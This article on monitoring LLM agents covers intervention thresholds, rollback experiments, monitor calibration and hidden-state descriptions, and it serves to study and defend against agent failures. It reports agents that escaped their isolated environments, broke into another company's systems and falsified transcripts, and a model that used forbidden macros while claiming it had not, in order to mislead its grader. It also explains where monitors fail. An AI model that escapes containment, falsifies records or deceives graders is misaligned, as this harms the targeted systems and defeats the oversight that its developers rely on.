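Intervening raises an agent's success rate only if $p > d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the agent's failure rate without intervention, $r$ is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of successful runs that it causes to fail. In a pilot test of Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the predicted gain from intervening was about 4.5 percentage points. If an agent with the same $r$ and $d$ failed only 40% of the time, intervening would lower its success rate by about 29 points.

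Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying any intervention. The estimate will be rough if the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. At the pilot's success rate, 50 tasks yield only about five successes from which to estimate $d$.

They attribute most of the harm to how badly some agents handle corrections, and estimate that even perfect failure prediction would have gained at most 4 to 8 points. Asking a person can avoid this problem. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the agent can resume from the same state, with no warning added to its input. The false alarm then wastes time but doesn't spoil the task, unless the reviewer gives bad advice or the delay itself does harm.

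In Dubey's repair experiment, agents gathered facts with tools and calculated a total. Simple programs then recomputed the total from the tool results and checked whether the agent had made every required call. On 120 episodes collected after the checks were final, the programs caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs.

After a failed check, the system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and ran it again. Dubey compared several versions of this on 55 wrong answers.

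| What the agent was told after the rollback | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| To check its work | 36% |
| Which check had failed | 45% |
| Which check had failed, with the figures | 36% |

Naming the failed check raised overall success from 52% to 73%. The checks had flagged no correct runs, so the message did not spoil any. The other messages may also have helped, but their advantage over no message was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of messages tested.

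These results depended on programs that could verify the answer and on actions the system could undo. A rollback restores the conversation but can't restore, for example, a deleted customer database. Retrying also didn't help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result. Ending the run did help, and cut one kind of endless loop from 30 steps to 10.

Dubey's statistical monitors were less dependable than the checks. A monitor calibrated on Qwen and used on Llama had an AUROC of 0.53 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama raised its AUROC to 0.89. Changing an agent's model can therefore make a monitor useless without any visible fault in the monitor.

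### Matching the response to the risk

An operator can avoid many unnecessary interruptions by choosing from several responses.

| Response | Main cost | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Log the step | Storage | The signal is weak and the action is easy to undo |
| Run a stronger monitor | Computation and a short delay | The score is doubtful |
| Ask for confirmation | A person's attention to one action | The action is hard to undo, but the rest of the plan seems sound |
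| Pause the agent | Delay to the whole task | The agent may have misunderstood the task |
| Hand over to a person | Time to learn the task and finish it | The agent keeps failing or may be deceiving its overseers |

Whether an agent stops to ask should depend on both the score and the stakes. A strange hidden state may justify only a log entry when the agent is reading a file, but the same score could justify asking a person before a bank transfer. The pause also has to leave things in a safe condition, since stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could be worse than letting it finish.

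Escalating to a supposedly stronger monitor helps only if that monitor is more accurate than the first. Dubey initially assumed a language-model judge that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 2% of healthy cases. When Dubey tested a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. In a simulation with those measured rates, calling the judge only on selected steps recovered 43% of the failures that judging every step would have caught, compared with 82% under the original assumption. The judge still caught all 21 cases in which an agent drifted from its goal, but it caught only 18% of those with corrupted information, all of which the statistical monitor caught.

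All of these responses also require the monitor to be running. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

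The same incident shows why it helps to log hidden states as well as transcripts. Outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved. They also found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Recorded hidden states would have given the investigators a second source of evidence.

### What the reviewer needs to see

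A message saying "anomaly score 7.3" gives a reviewer almost nothing to act on. To decide whether the deletion command should run, the reviewer needs to see the exact command, the system it will affect, the number of records at risk, whether there is a backup, and the user's original request. These facts should come directly from the database and other tools, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. The nearest past cases can show what the detector is comparing the command with.

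It would also help to know what the agent takes the situation to be. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, try to provide this by describing hidden states in words. They consist of two language models. One turns a hidden state $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other tries to reconstruct $h$ from that text alone. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

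$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $R$ is the model that reconstructs the vector. The trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. Nobody has to label what a hidden state means, so the method can bring up things a developer hadn't thought to look for.

In one case, the developers told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its hidden states referred to misleading the grader, but its visible output never mentioned this.

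A reviewer could easily misread such a description in another case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and noticed the discrepancy as it answered, and had not planned to deceive anyone. A second method of tracing Claude's computation supported the conclusion that it had worked out the answer first.

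### False claims and the cost of reading

The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other ways.

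The reconstruction step is only a weak check. Removing a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy for judging individual claims. A false claim on the right theme can still help recover the vector.

A reviewer can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't do the same for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the ones they would most want to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims only for statements about the text, so they treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods. This approach suits an investigation better than a decision that has to be made in 30 seconds.

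The computation required also limits where an operator can use these descriptions. Each one takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token session would require generating 5 million. A practical system could describe only the tokens of a command that another detector had flagged. Choosing tokens at random risks missing the relevant ones. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, its suspicion that it was being tested appeared less often in descriptions of 50 random tokens than in its written reasoning. The sample mostly missed the passage where the suspicion appeared.

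In the database episode, an accurate description at step 3 might be "routine clean-up of a test database". The agent doesn't know about the error, so this description alone wouldn't reveal it. But if the reviewer also saw a notice that the address belongs to the live system, they would see that the agent had mistaken the live database for a test one.

### From audits to live monitoring

Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Monitoring agents while they work goes further. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read hidden states, because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

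The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that better tools won't fully remove this uncertainty. Models compute with vectors, and any translation into words can lose information, so a safeguard that depends on one can never be completely sound. Mickens recommends adding protections that work whatever the model is computing, such as taint tracking, in which software follows the data a model produces and keeps it away from parts of the system that people have listed in advance. In the database episode, taint tracking could keep the agent's command from reaching the live records until a person approved it, even if every detector gave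 a normal reading.
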